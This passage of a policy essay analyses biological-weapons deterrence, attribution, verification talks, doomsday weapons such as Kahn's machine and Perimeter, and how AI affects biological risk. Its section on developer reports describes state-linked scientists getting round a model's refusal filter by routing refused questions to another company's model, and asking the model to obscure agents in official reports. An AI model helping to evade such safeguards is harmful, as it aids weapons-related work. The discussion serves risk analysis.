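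COVID-19 is the closest recent test, and it is fairly reassuring. The disease killed more than a million Americans during a bitter rivalry with China. President Trump called it worse than Pearl Harbor, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan, but neither government responded with force. This was an easy test in some respects, because the two countries were not in a military crisis and China was the first to suffer.

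Because a disease leaves missiles intact, a state with secure nuclear forces can wait months for better evidence and still retaliate. Most of the pressure to act sooner would be political, although leaders might also fear a second release or an invasion timed to exploit the epidemic. Demanding strong proof would let some attackers go unpunished, but that seems acceptable for a nuclear response, since a mistaken strike could start the war that the threat of retaliation was supposed to prevent.

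### Threatening a nuclear response

American governments have for years left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that honoured their non-proliferation commitments, but reserved the right to change this if the biological threat grew. The Trump administration's 2018 review limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians or infrastructure. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of the arsenal, but also wanted it to deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects. A large biological attack could presumably qualify under either the 2018 or the 2022 review.

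The US position in 2026 is similarly open-ended. In a March speech, Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for both nuclear deterrence and biological defence, said that the United States had a wide range of responses and that anyone using biological weapons would "regret their choice". Tune (2026), in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, reports neither an explicit nuclear threat nor a promise to refrain from a nuclear response. An update to the Biodefense Posture Review was still to come.

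Russia's published policy since at least 2010 has allowed a nuclear response to attacks with other weapons of mass destruction, and in 2003 India reserved the same option for major biological or chemical attacks. China maintains that it will never use nuclear weapons first, though Pilch and Pomper note that some Chinese military experts have argued for exceptions.

Supporters of ambiguity argue that it makes an attacker consider the worst response without committing the victim to it. They often cite the 1991 Gulf War. In January of that year, the American secretary of state, James Baker, brought Iraq a letter warning of terrible consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had biological weapons ready but did not use them, and Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that they had understood the warning as a nuclear threat. President George H.W. Bush had privately decided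 against nuclear retaliation.

The case is less clear than it looks, because the same letter also warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and retreating Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire. Saddam Hussein may have been saving his biological weapons in case the coalition marched on Baghdad.

Critics doubt that such threats are believable. The Hoover essay points out that discussions of nuclear deterrence usually assume the victim would know it was under biological attack, and argues that the threat is much harder to make credible if the victim might not know. The damage might also be too small to justify a nuclear response, and a nuclear-armed attacker could retaliate. In 2000, the political scientist Scott Sagan raised a different objection, the "commitment trap". A president who has threatened a nuclear response to a biological attack may feel obliged to carry it out to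 protect American credibility, even if another response would make more sense. This could turn a limited war into a nuclear one.

Whether a threat of punishment works also depends on whom it is meant to deter. Kadlec was speaking at the launch of the National Defense University's framework for deterring biological weapons. The university (NDU) is a US military institution for senior officers and officials. The framework rests on what its sponsors call the four Cs: the capability to respond, credibility, clear communication and commitment. In practice, it combines preparing for attacks, limiting adversaries' access to expertise, and identifying those responsible.

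A government has territory, forces and leaders that a victim can threaten, so credible attribution and a clear warning may be enough to deter it. A government with nuclear weapons is harder to threaten, and sanctions or conventional strikes may be more believable than a nuclear response. A terrorist group may have no territory to lose and its members may welcome death, so keeping pathogens and expertise out of its hands and warning any state that might sponsor it are more useful than threatening it. The relevant threat against a lone scientist is arrest.

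The hardest case is a group that wants to provoke a war between two states. Promising nuclear retaliation gives such a group more reason to attack, because it wants the retaliation. Publicly requiring strong evidence before any nuclear response would make its plan less attractive, but might also reassure a government that hoped to attack covertly. Deterrence by denial, through better public health, avoids this dilemma because it does not require identifying the attacker.

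### Why suspicion persists in peacetime

When an outbreak begins, officials' suspicion of a rival depends heavily on what they already believe about its laboratories. Those laboratories are hard to judge from outside because scientists often need a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine against it. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore bans biological agents unless a peaceful purpose, such as developing a vaccine, justifies both the type and the amount. This rule covers even pathogens nobody has yet discovered, but it is much harder to check what an agent is for than to inspect a missile.

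In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb, without a live agent, to understand the threat. American officials considered the work defensive and therefore legal. They would probably have been less willing to accept that explanation for a similar project in Russia.

The Korean peninsula shows how the same ambiguity can alarm both sides. In 2015 the United States admitted that an army laboratory had mistakenly sent live anthrax to dozens of laboratories, including one in South Korea. That year Kim Jong Un toured a North Korean pesticide plant whose equipment could also produce anthrax, and many Western analysts took the visit as a veiled threat. Pilch and Pomper found little public evidence for or against the American judgement that North Korea has an offensive programme.

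Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange annual reports on their biological activities, but nobody checks them. North Korea has submitted none since 1990. China submits them but lets only other members read them. The US State Department has complained that China's reports never disclosed the offensive programme it believes China had until at least the late 1980s. Pilch and Pomper found no corroborated public evidence that the programme ever existed. Neither country can easily establish whether the US suspicion is correct.

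A member of the Biological Weapons Convention can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. Russia tried this in 2022, after accusing the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity, and only China voted with it. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) write in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* that Russia's accusations were one reason the convention's members began discussing verification again.

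### Verification talks and AI

The Biological Weapons Convention had 188 members in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025), but it has never had a formal system for checking whether they comply. Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating one. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research.

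In 2022 the members created a working group to try again, covering verification and six other subjects. The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and continued its work into 2026, with three sessions scheduled for that year. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5 percent of the draft text. That figure overstates how close the talks are to a verification system, because the delegates' agreement on verification is mostly about what future discussions might cover. Even that agreement is provisional until they accept the whole report.

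The group works by consensus, so one country can block the result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two that have objected in recent sessions, and reports that the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that the process might collapse without an agreement.

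Even willing states would struggle to design good inspections. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and look for missing material, but a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and destroy it before inspectors arrive. The traditional approach relies on lists of dangerous pathogens and visits to declared sites, and both are increasingly inadequate, according to the International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). A list is of little use against a new organism, and cheaper equipment means more places could grow dangerous pathogens.

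In September 2025 Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Presumably such a system could compare countries' reports with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, and flag discrepancies.

AI might also help with attribution, which is one of the aims of the NDU framework. In 2020 Ethan Alley and colleagues trained a model to identify which of more than 1,300 laboratories had designed a piece of engineered DNA, and it was right about 70 percent of the time. However, the model learned from designs that the laboratories had shared openly, and a secret weapons laboratory would not have contributed any. The method also would not work on a natural pathogen, which has no engineered DNA to analyze.

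False alarms would be a serious problem for verification. If 5 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories were working on weapons, an AI system that flagged 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest would flag about 100 innocent laboratories along with four or five guilty ones. Inspectors could still visit 105 sites much more easily than 10,000. Without inspections, though, each government would have a longer list of foreign laboratories to worry about. Rivals would also have to trust the system's data and its developer, and Russia and China are unlikely to accept the results of an American model that they cannot examine.

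## Weapons of last resort: can a threat of uncontrollable harm keep the peace?

Knowing who attacked does not help a state that has nothing left to retaliate with. Suppose a rival could destroy most of a state's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest. The state could no longer strike chosen targets, but it might still be able to release something that needs no aiming, such as heavy radioactive fallout or a contagious disease. If the rival believed this, it would no longer expect a disarming strike to make it safe. F, its loss from striking first, would rise back towards S, and deterrence would work again.

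A doomsday weapon takes this idea furthest. It would harm the attacker, the victim and bystanders alike, and its few supporters hold that this makes an attack on its owner unthinkable. In the strongest version of their argument, the owner also has no reason to go first, because the weapon cannot destroy a rival's missiles and using it would be close to suicide. A rival that leaves the owner alone should therefore have nothing to fear.

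### Kahn's doomsday machine

RAND strategist Herman Kahn made the idea famous in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined spending $10 billion on a device that could kill everyone on Earth. It would sit thousands of feet underground, and a computer linked to sensors across the United States would set it off if five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn was not recommending the device. A magazine introduction to the passage, reprinted as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014), explains that he was attacking the common view that any nuclear war would be automatic and total.

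Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. In an essay from the same year, *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (Kahn, 1960), he judged that the machine would probably beat any existing or proposed weapon on the first five. An enemy could hardly destroy it in time, anyone could understand the threat, and it would not depend on officials who might lose their nerve. He thought an accident was less likely than with a dispersed force such as the Polaris submarines, because the machine would have few buttons and engineers could see where trouble might start. He still considered the risk of an accident too high to accept.

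The machine was not controllable enough. If deterrence broke down, it would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. Replacing the computer with a person would not help enough, because no Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

Kahn thought the United States and its allies would reluctantly live with the possibility of 100 or 200 million deaths in a nuclear war, but not with one or two billion, even if the deterrent became more reliable. A rough calculation with an invented failure rate supports him. If ordinary forces have a 2 percent chance of failing to prevent a war that would kill 200 million people, the expected toll is 4 million. A machine that would kill all 3 billion people then alive has the same expected toll only if its chance of failing is about 0.13 percent, one-fifteenth the chance for ordinary forces, and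 nobody could test whether it was that reliable.

Kahn also considered using the machine against lesser provocations. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected any of them. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from having a machine. Even with one machine, Kahn doubted that anyone could write rules clear enough to prevent a fatal disagreement about what they meant.

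In two years of briefings, Kahn found that almost all senior officers and officials rejected the idea, and that the exceptions were mostly scientists and engineers. He expected satisfied powers such as the United States and the Soviet Union to keep rejecting it. He worried more about a future state like the Germany of 1933, rich enough to build the machine and "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". Such a state could attack its neighbours under the machine's protection. This is a serious problem for the reassuring version of the argument, because a weapon can make its owner more aggressive in other ways even if the owner would never use it first.

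Kahn did not believe any country would build a doomsday machine by accident, and Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 Kahn was certain none existed. Ellsberg came to think the superpowers had built one without meaning to. Research since 1983 has suggested that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause famine around the world, though scientists still disagree about how severe the effects would be. Even if Ellsberg was right, the prospect of famine could not have deterred anyone in the 1960s, because nobody knew about it.

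### Perimeter

The Soviet Union did build a system with a similar trigger, usually known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what seemed to be an ordinary test. Blair (1993) revealed in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the Soviets had been rehearsing how to launch their arsenal after an attack had killed its commanders. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system.

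In Blair's account, the general staff activates the system by sending part of the launch codes to a special radio station. Equipment at the station monitors for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detects both, it launches rockets that carry transmitters instead of warheads. These fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order to fire, and the surviving missiles launch without any action by their crews.

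Perimeter falls well short of Kahn's machine. It would launch the same missiles that Soviet commanders would have launched, and it does nothing until the general staff activates it. It also seems to leave some room for human judgement, although accounts differ. Blair describes a small team carrying out mechanical procedures. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes one man in a bunker with a launch button. According to *the dead hand* (2009), declassified interviews with former Soviet officials raise the possibility that the system was fully automatic, but some of those officials doubted that it was reliable or even fully deployed. An officer who could refuse to fire would provide some of the control that Kahn's machine lacked.

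The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have deterred the Americans, but it may have been more useful for calming Soviet leaders. Two Soviet veterans told the journalist Nicholas Thompson for his 2009 *Wired* article that a leader who was sure of retaliation after his death would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. The reasoning is sound, though people who worked on the system might be expected to say this.

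Russia still has part of this capability. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists three launchers, deployed in 2022, whose missiles carry a command and control module. Little public evidence shows how much of the rest is automatic today.

### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, designed to cross an ocean and strike a coast. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 as one of several answers to American missile defences. A torpedo avoids interceptors built to stop missiles, so the motive is close to the one in the argument for doomsday weapons.

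The programme is moving slowly. Russia had planned to have the *Khabarovsk*, which can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes, in service in 2020, but the submarine only began sea trials in August 2026, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). In October 2025 Putin claimed that a Poseidon had run on its reactor for the first time after launch from a submarine. Russian experts expect the first to go on combat duty before 2030, according to 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the newspaper *Izvestia*.

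At its claimed speed of 110 to 130 kilometres an hour, a Poseidon would need three to four days to travel its reported range of 10,000 kilometres. The consultancy Grey Dynamics, in *Signal and Substance*, doubts that it is so fast. Even the claimed speed is far too slow for a disarming strike, and Nilsen describes the Poseidon as a weapon for the later stages of a nuclear war. Experts quoted in Gazzetta's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, a Greek summary of reporting by the *Telegraph*, also think Russia is very unlikely to use it unless a nuclear war has already begun. They think part of its value is psychological.

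People call Poseidon a doomsday weapon mainly for dramatic effect. Someone has to decide to launch it, and it can reach only coastal targets. Russian state media have suggested giving it a warhead that would spread extra fallout, but even that warhead would do most of its harm near where it exploded.

### Iraq's biological weapons in 1990–91

Iraq came closer to a biological threat of last resort, though its weapons would have done far less damage. In 1995, after years of denial, Iraq told UN inspectors that it had filled 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents and had sent them to several sites by January 1991. The inspectors later recovered remains of these weapons and found traces of biological agents on some of them, which is good evidence that Iraq had filled at least part of the stock.

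The evidence that Saddam Hussein delegated authority to use chemical and biological weapons is weaker. In October 1995 the inspectors reported an Iraqi statement that commanders could launch chemical and biological warheads if Baghdad suffered a nuclear attack. They added that this did not prove Iraq meant to use them only in retaliation. Charles Duelfer, the inspectors' deputy head for much of the 1990s, told the US Senate in 2002 that the trigger was instead an American advance on Baghdad. In a recording from January 1991, which American investigators published in 2004, Saddam tells his advisers that if the officers cannot hear his voice, someone else will give them the order. That sounds more like a plan for succession than permission to fire without an order.

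If the commanders had such permission, it was dangerous. Coalition aircraft bombed Baghdad for weeks and targeted Iraqi communications. An officer who lost contact with the capital would have had to guess whether the condition for launching had been met.

Duelfer reported that Iraqi officials thought these weapons had helped keep the Americans out of Baghdad. President George H.W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later gave other reasons for not advancing on the city, including the limits of the UN mandate and the likelihood that the coalition would break up. Iraq had also not disclosed its biological weapons, although the coalition suspected them and vaccinated many of its troops. In 2003 the same suspicion helped bring about an invasion that did reach Baghdad, so the belief that a state has such weapons does not always protect it.

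Iraq's weapons were also not strictly doomsday weapons. Their agents did not spread easily from person to person, and Iraq needed missiles or aircraft to deliver them. A rival with effective defences could have stopped many of these weapons.

### A state that falls behind in AI

A state could avoid the delivery problem by threatening harm that starts on its own territory and spreads. In the 2026 essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale imagines that the United States or China has taken a large lead in AI by the mid-2030s. If AI made a disarming strike feasible and the leader could intercept the few missiles that survived, Pimpale thinks the lagging state might give up on precise retaliation and threaten indiscriminate harm.

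His main example is the salted bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to produce as much fallout as possible. The lagging state would install them on its own territory and threaten to set them off there. The leading state's defences would have no missile to intercept, and the wind would carry some of the fallout to its people.

But most fallout lands near the explosion, and the United States and China are far apart. The leading state could also prepare, because the lagging state would have to announce the bombs for them to deter anyone. Pimpale cites Kahn's scheme for grading food by contamination, which reserved the cleanest for children and pregnant women. He estimates that tens of thousands to millions of people might die in the leading country, and expects disruption similar to the COVID-19 pandemic even if its precautions worked. He concludes that enough of these bombs would probably be a good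 deterrent. That seems too optimistic if deaths were at the low end of his range, because a government prepared to start a nuclear war has presumably already accepted some risk of losing a city, which would be worse than tens of thousands of deaths.

Pimpale raises several objections himself. Countries outside the rivalry would have "everything to lose from doomsday weapons, and absolutely nothing to gain", and their sanctions could weaken the rest of the lagging state's defences. The leading state's preparations would steadily reduce the value of the threat, so the lagging state would have to keep making the weapon more dangerous. A military rushing to develop biological weapons might also cause a devastating laboratory leak. People living near salted bombs would object too. He thinks China could suppress this opposition, but that it might stop an American programme, as local resistance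 helped to block a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

He has withheld his section on biological weapons, which reads only "Redacted for now". That is a sensible precaution, but it means nobody can check a part of the argument that may matter a good deal. He writes that doomsday weapons could raise the death toll to billions, mostly in countries outside the conflict. His published discussion of fallout does not support a figure that high, so the estimate presumably rests on the biological section. A contagious weapon also depends on surprise, which its owner would lose by announcing it.

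### Would anyone believe the threat?

Releasing a doomsday weapon after a disarming strike would not restore anything a state had lost. Kahn made a similar point about ordinary retaliation in a passage collected by John Wohlstetter in *Herman Kahn* (2010). A president whose anger had cooled would see that he could not undo the damage, and might prefer to make the best of a bad situation. Salted bombs make the problem worse, because they would first kill the state's own survivors. Pimpale thinks a rival might well suspect a bluff.

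But a rival does not have to be convinced. Let G be what it expects to gain from a disarming strike, D the harm the doomsday weapon would do to it, and c its estimate of the chance that an attack would lead to that harm. The threat deters the rival when

cD > G.

With invented values of G = 10 and D = 100, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough. This is why Kahn thought a small risk of utter destruction might deter nations more effectively than the certainty of lesser damage. The value of c also includes the chance of an accident, since an attack on a laboratory might release the agent inside it, whatever the victim's government had decided.

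The rival's preparations can undo this advantage. If vaccines, shelters and food stores reduce D from 100 to 15, the rival has to think the threat at least 67 percent likely to be carried out before it holds back. A doomsday threat can therefore deter a rival that strongly doubts it when the harm would be enormous, but it deters poorly if the rival can limit the harm.

A state can also make its threat more believable by handing the decision to retaliate to a machine or to officers in the field. Each such step makes retaliation more certain but also makes a mistaken launch more likely. Perimeter and the reported Iraqi orders both delegated the decision at least in part. According to Blair, US commanders also had authority from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership.

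### The cost of keeping it ready

A contagious agent can escape from its laboratory even if no government ever decides to use it, while a nuclear bomb in storage has little chance of going off. An accident like the one at Sverdlovsk, but with an agent chosen because nobody could contain it, might be as bad as the attack the weapon was supposed to prevent.

This risk weakens deterrence as well as safety, because deterrence depends on the rival being better off if it does not attack. Let e be the chance that the weapon will harm the rival even in peacetime, and assume that an attack would remove this danger. The condition becomes

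(c − e)D > G.

If c is 0.20 and the other values stay at 100 and 10, the threat works only while e is below 0.10. If a weapon has a 1 percent chance of escaping each year, its cumulative chance of escape passes 0.10 in the eleventh year. A rival that looks that far ahead might then see an attack as the safer choice, even though it believes the threat as much as before.

The owner could try to reduce the danger by keeping the weapon unfinished and completing it only in a crisis. Perimeter works a little like this, since it stays inactive in peacetime. Blair thought that no one could know how likely it was to cause an accidental launch, but that the risk clearly rose in a nuclear crisis, when the general staff would switch it on. The idea was hopeless for Kahn's machine, because a crisis would be over long before anyone could build one. Even if the state did most of the work in advance, its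 rival might see the final preparations and conclude that it had only days left to attack.

### Would a rival attack before it was finished?

Kahn thought many people would see building a doomsday machine as the greatest provocation short of an attack, and some would consider it worse than an attack. The rival would have a strong motive to strike before the weapon works, when striking is safest. During that time, the state building it would be paying for a weapon that did not yet protect it.

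Secrecy would help only until the weapon was ready, when the state would have to reveal it quickly and convincingly. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has finished a doomsday machine but is waiting a few days to announce it, and an American general attacks in the meantime. Salted bombs would be particularly hard to hide, according to Pimpale, because they would be large and immobile. Like missile silos, they would also be vulnerable to a surprise strike, and a rival able to destroy nearly all of a state's missiles could probably destroy many of these bombs too.

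Poseidon is some evidence that governments do not always attack such projects. Nilsen's newspaper, the *Barents Observer*, first reported on it in 2016, and no country has attacked the shipyard or the test sites. But Russia could retaliate for such an attack with its hundreds of ordinary missiles. The state in Pimpale's scenario would turn to a doomsday weapon because it no longer trusted its missiles, so it could not count on them to deter an attack while it built the weapon.

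A state might get through this period if its old forces still worked well enough when it started work on the weapon. That would mean starting years before it needed the weapon, when its leaders would have the least reason to accept the cost and the danger to their own people. Countries other than its main rival would also have a motive to stop it. Kahn warned against threatening neutral countries with destruction in someone else's quarrel, because most of their people "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world". A contagious weapon, or one based on mirror bacteria, would give nearly every government a reason to help the rival find it.

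## AI and the balance between biological attack and defence

Biological attacks, and threats to carry them out, are much less effective if the rival can limit the harm. Advanced AI might help attackers develop agents that existing vaccines do not stop, but it might also help defenders detect outbreaks sooner and treat them faster. Whether biological weapons become harder to defend against probably depends on which of these happens first and on who is attacking whom.

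A novice might use AI to learn methods that trained scientists already know. More people could then cause an outbreak, but probably with familiar diseases, for which vaccines or treatments may exist. A state already employs experts, so it would gain if AI let them make a weapon with more predictable effects or one that a rival's vaccines did not stop, or if a much smaller staff could do the same work. Most published tests concern novices, but the danger of war between states depends mainly on what AI adds to experts' work.

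### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks. Three of the tasks represented the core of producing a virus, and participants used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

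Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, so the difference means very little. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

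The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

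The trial shows very little about states, because its participants struggled mainly from a lack of practical skills, and a government can hire people who have them. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the relevant skills. Experts might gain more from AI than novices do, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or less, because they already know most of what a chatbot could tell them. Hong and colleagues found few earlier studies of practical laboratory work, and those had ten participants or fewer.

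### What developers have reported

AI companies test their models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. When Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in 2025, they were mainly worried about novices, and both described the step as a precaution. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic is more worried about experts. The company says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. It says the evidence on its current models "is no longer certain", and that it has therefore restricted a wide range of biological questions on the most recent ones.

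That is a company's judgement of its own products, and outsiders cannot fully check it. Anthropic has a commercial reason to play down the danger, but it may also benefit from a reputation for powerful models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body that helped to fund the trial with novices, warns that testing general AI systems and specialised biological software separately may miss abilities they have only when combined.

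Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which scientists, several with links to a state, used its model Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The report does not name the countries or institutions, or claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The safeguards had more mixed results than the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggests.

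In the first case, a filter did block the request, which was for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and the work would have taken place at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator of the platform the scientists used returned within days, and set up the platform to use another company's model for questions that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the results.

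A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave limited and mostly clerical help. In the third case, Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a complete grant application for a state-linked laboratory in about an hour. The project concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, but the filters allowed it because its stated aim involved weakening a virus. The last two researchers worked on toxins, which are not contagious, and the filters hardly hindered them before Anthropic banned their accounts.

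Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These cases are good evidence that scientists in state programmes want American models and will go to some trouble to get them. They do not show that Claude gave anyone an ability they lacked, since an expert could have written the same grant application more slowly. Anthropic says the cases do not mean an attack with Claude's help is imminent. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, calls the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to a Greek summary of another New York Times analysis on enikos.gr.

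Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons, and that the United States must keep these AI models from their researchers. His claim about China goes further than the American government's assessment of April 2025.

The disclosures also suggest that a scientist who consults a foreign company's model may reveal what a secret programme is doing. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in official progress reports, and so showed Anthropic what the reports were meant to hide. AI companies might therefore notice a programme that intelligence agencies had missed, though a state can avoid this exposure by running its own model. A rival state that hears only that "state-linked" scientists are studying dangerous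 viruses may also mistake ordinary research for weapons work.

### Viruses designed by AI

The clearest new capability has come from models trained on DNA, which learn patterns in genomes much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used two such models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The work first appeared in September 2025, and the journal *Science* published it in August 2026. The team started from the virus ΦX174. Scientists know this virus so well that they could tell how novel each design was, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*.

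The researchers built 285 of the designs and 16 worked, or just under 6 percent, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some killed bacteria more effectively than ΦX174 did, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174. The researchers hope that such mixtures will eventually treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

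This does not show that AI can invent a pandemic. The viruses are very small and simple, and War on the Rocks notes that the only designs that worked were at least 92 percent identical to an existing virus. People also had to do a good deal of laboratory work to turn the designs into viruses. The article concludes that the near-term danger from AI resembles the danger from natural pandemics, so the best preparation is to get better at stopping the kinds of virus we already know.

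The researchers also left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* describes a commentary in which Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University welcome this. They warn that further training could undo part of the protection, though they are unsure how easy that would be. They want the law to require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, rather than leave the checks voluntary. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives made a similar appeal in an open letter. Screening would probably do more to stop a terrorist than a state, which could make its own DNA or exempt its own laboratories.

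Slowing the development of the largest AI models might not help much either. According to War on the Rocks, the tools that matter most for designing biological molecules are specialised and far cheaper to build. They are also improving quickly. In 2022, about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a particular target did so, and by 2025 about half did. A small team can now make progress that once required a large one.

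For a state, being able to develop biological weapons with a smaller team may matter as much as any new ability AI provides. Foreign intelligence missed much of the Soviet programme, even though it was vast. If a few dozen people could do comparable work, a rival could never be confident that there was no programme. But even with better design, a military planner would not know how a contagious disease would spread through real populations.

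### Denying the attacker a result

Better defences would strengthen deterrence by denial. Let V be what a state would gain from a successful biological attack and s its chance of success. With F as its loss from going first, as before, an attack pays only when

sV > F.

Suppose V is 60. In the earlier illustration, a state that was exposed to the disease and fairly easy to identify had F = 75, so it would not attack even if success were certain. A state that was protected and hard to identify had F = 14, so it would attack whenever its chance of success, s, exceeded about 0.23. Defences that reduced s from 0.5 to 0.2 would deter it. Denial therefore matters most when the threat of punishment is weakest. The actual effect is slightly smaller, because a victim that suffered less might also retaliate less, which would reduce F.

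Stockpiling a vaccine against one disease may lead an attacker to prepare a different disease. Measures that work against many diseases, such as cleaning indoor air, largely avoid this problem. A government can also advertise them without revealing which diseases it is unprepared for.

### The race against an epidemic

Time is the main difficulty for the defender. Suppose that 100 people catch a new disease and that the number infected doubles every five days. After 100 days, with no response, it would have doubled 20 times and passed 100 million. Now suppose that masks, cleaner air and other precautions slow the doubling time to 15 days:

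| When the precautions start | People infected by day 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | about 105 million |
| Day 50 | about 1 million |
| Day 30 | about 160,000 |
| Already in place on day 0 | about 10,000 |

The numbers are invented, and a real epidemic would slow as people became immune or stayed at home. But they show why noticing an outbreak 20 days late can make it several times larger, and why precautions already in place help so much.

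Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows the limits of designing vaccines faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company finalised its vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and authorisation, while trials and manufacturing took most of the rest, so even an AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have made little difference to the date.

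This was still far quicker than the eight to ten years that Koblentz considered typical in 2004. The speed depended partly on earlier research into related viruses and partly on governments paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have vaccines ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. In the illustration above, that would be too late to prevent most infections unless something else had already slowed the disease.

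Vaccines must also reach people after they are authorised. By the end of 2021, the world had administered about nine billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received any. The same weapon may therefore be much harder for a poor country to defend against than for a rich one with its own vaccine factories.

### Noticing an outbreak early

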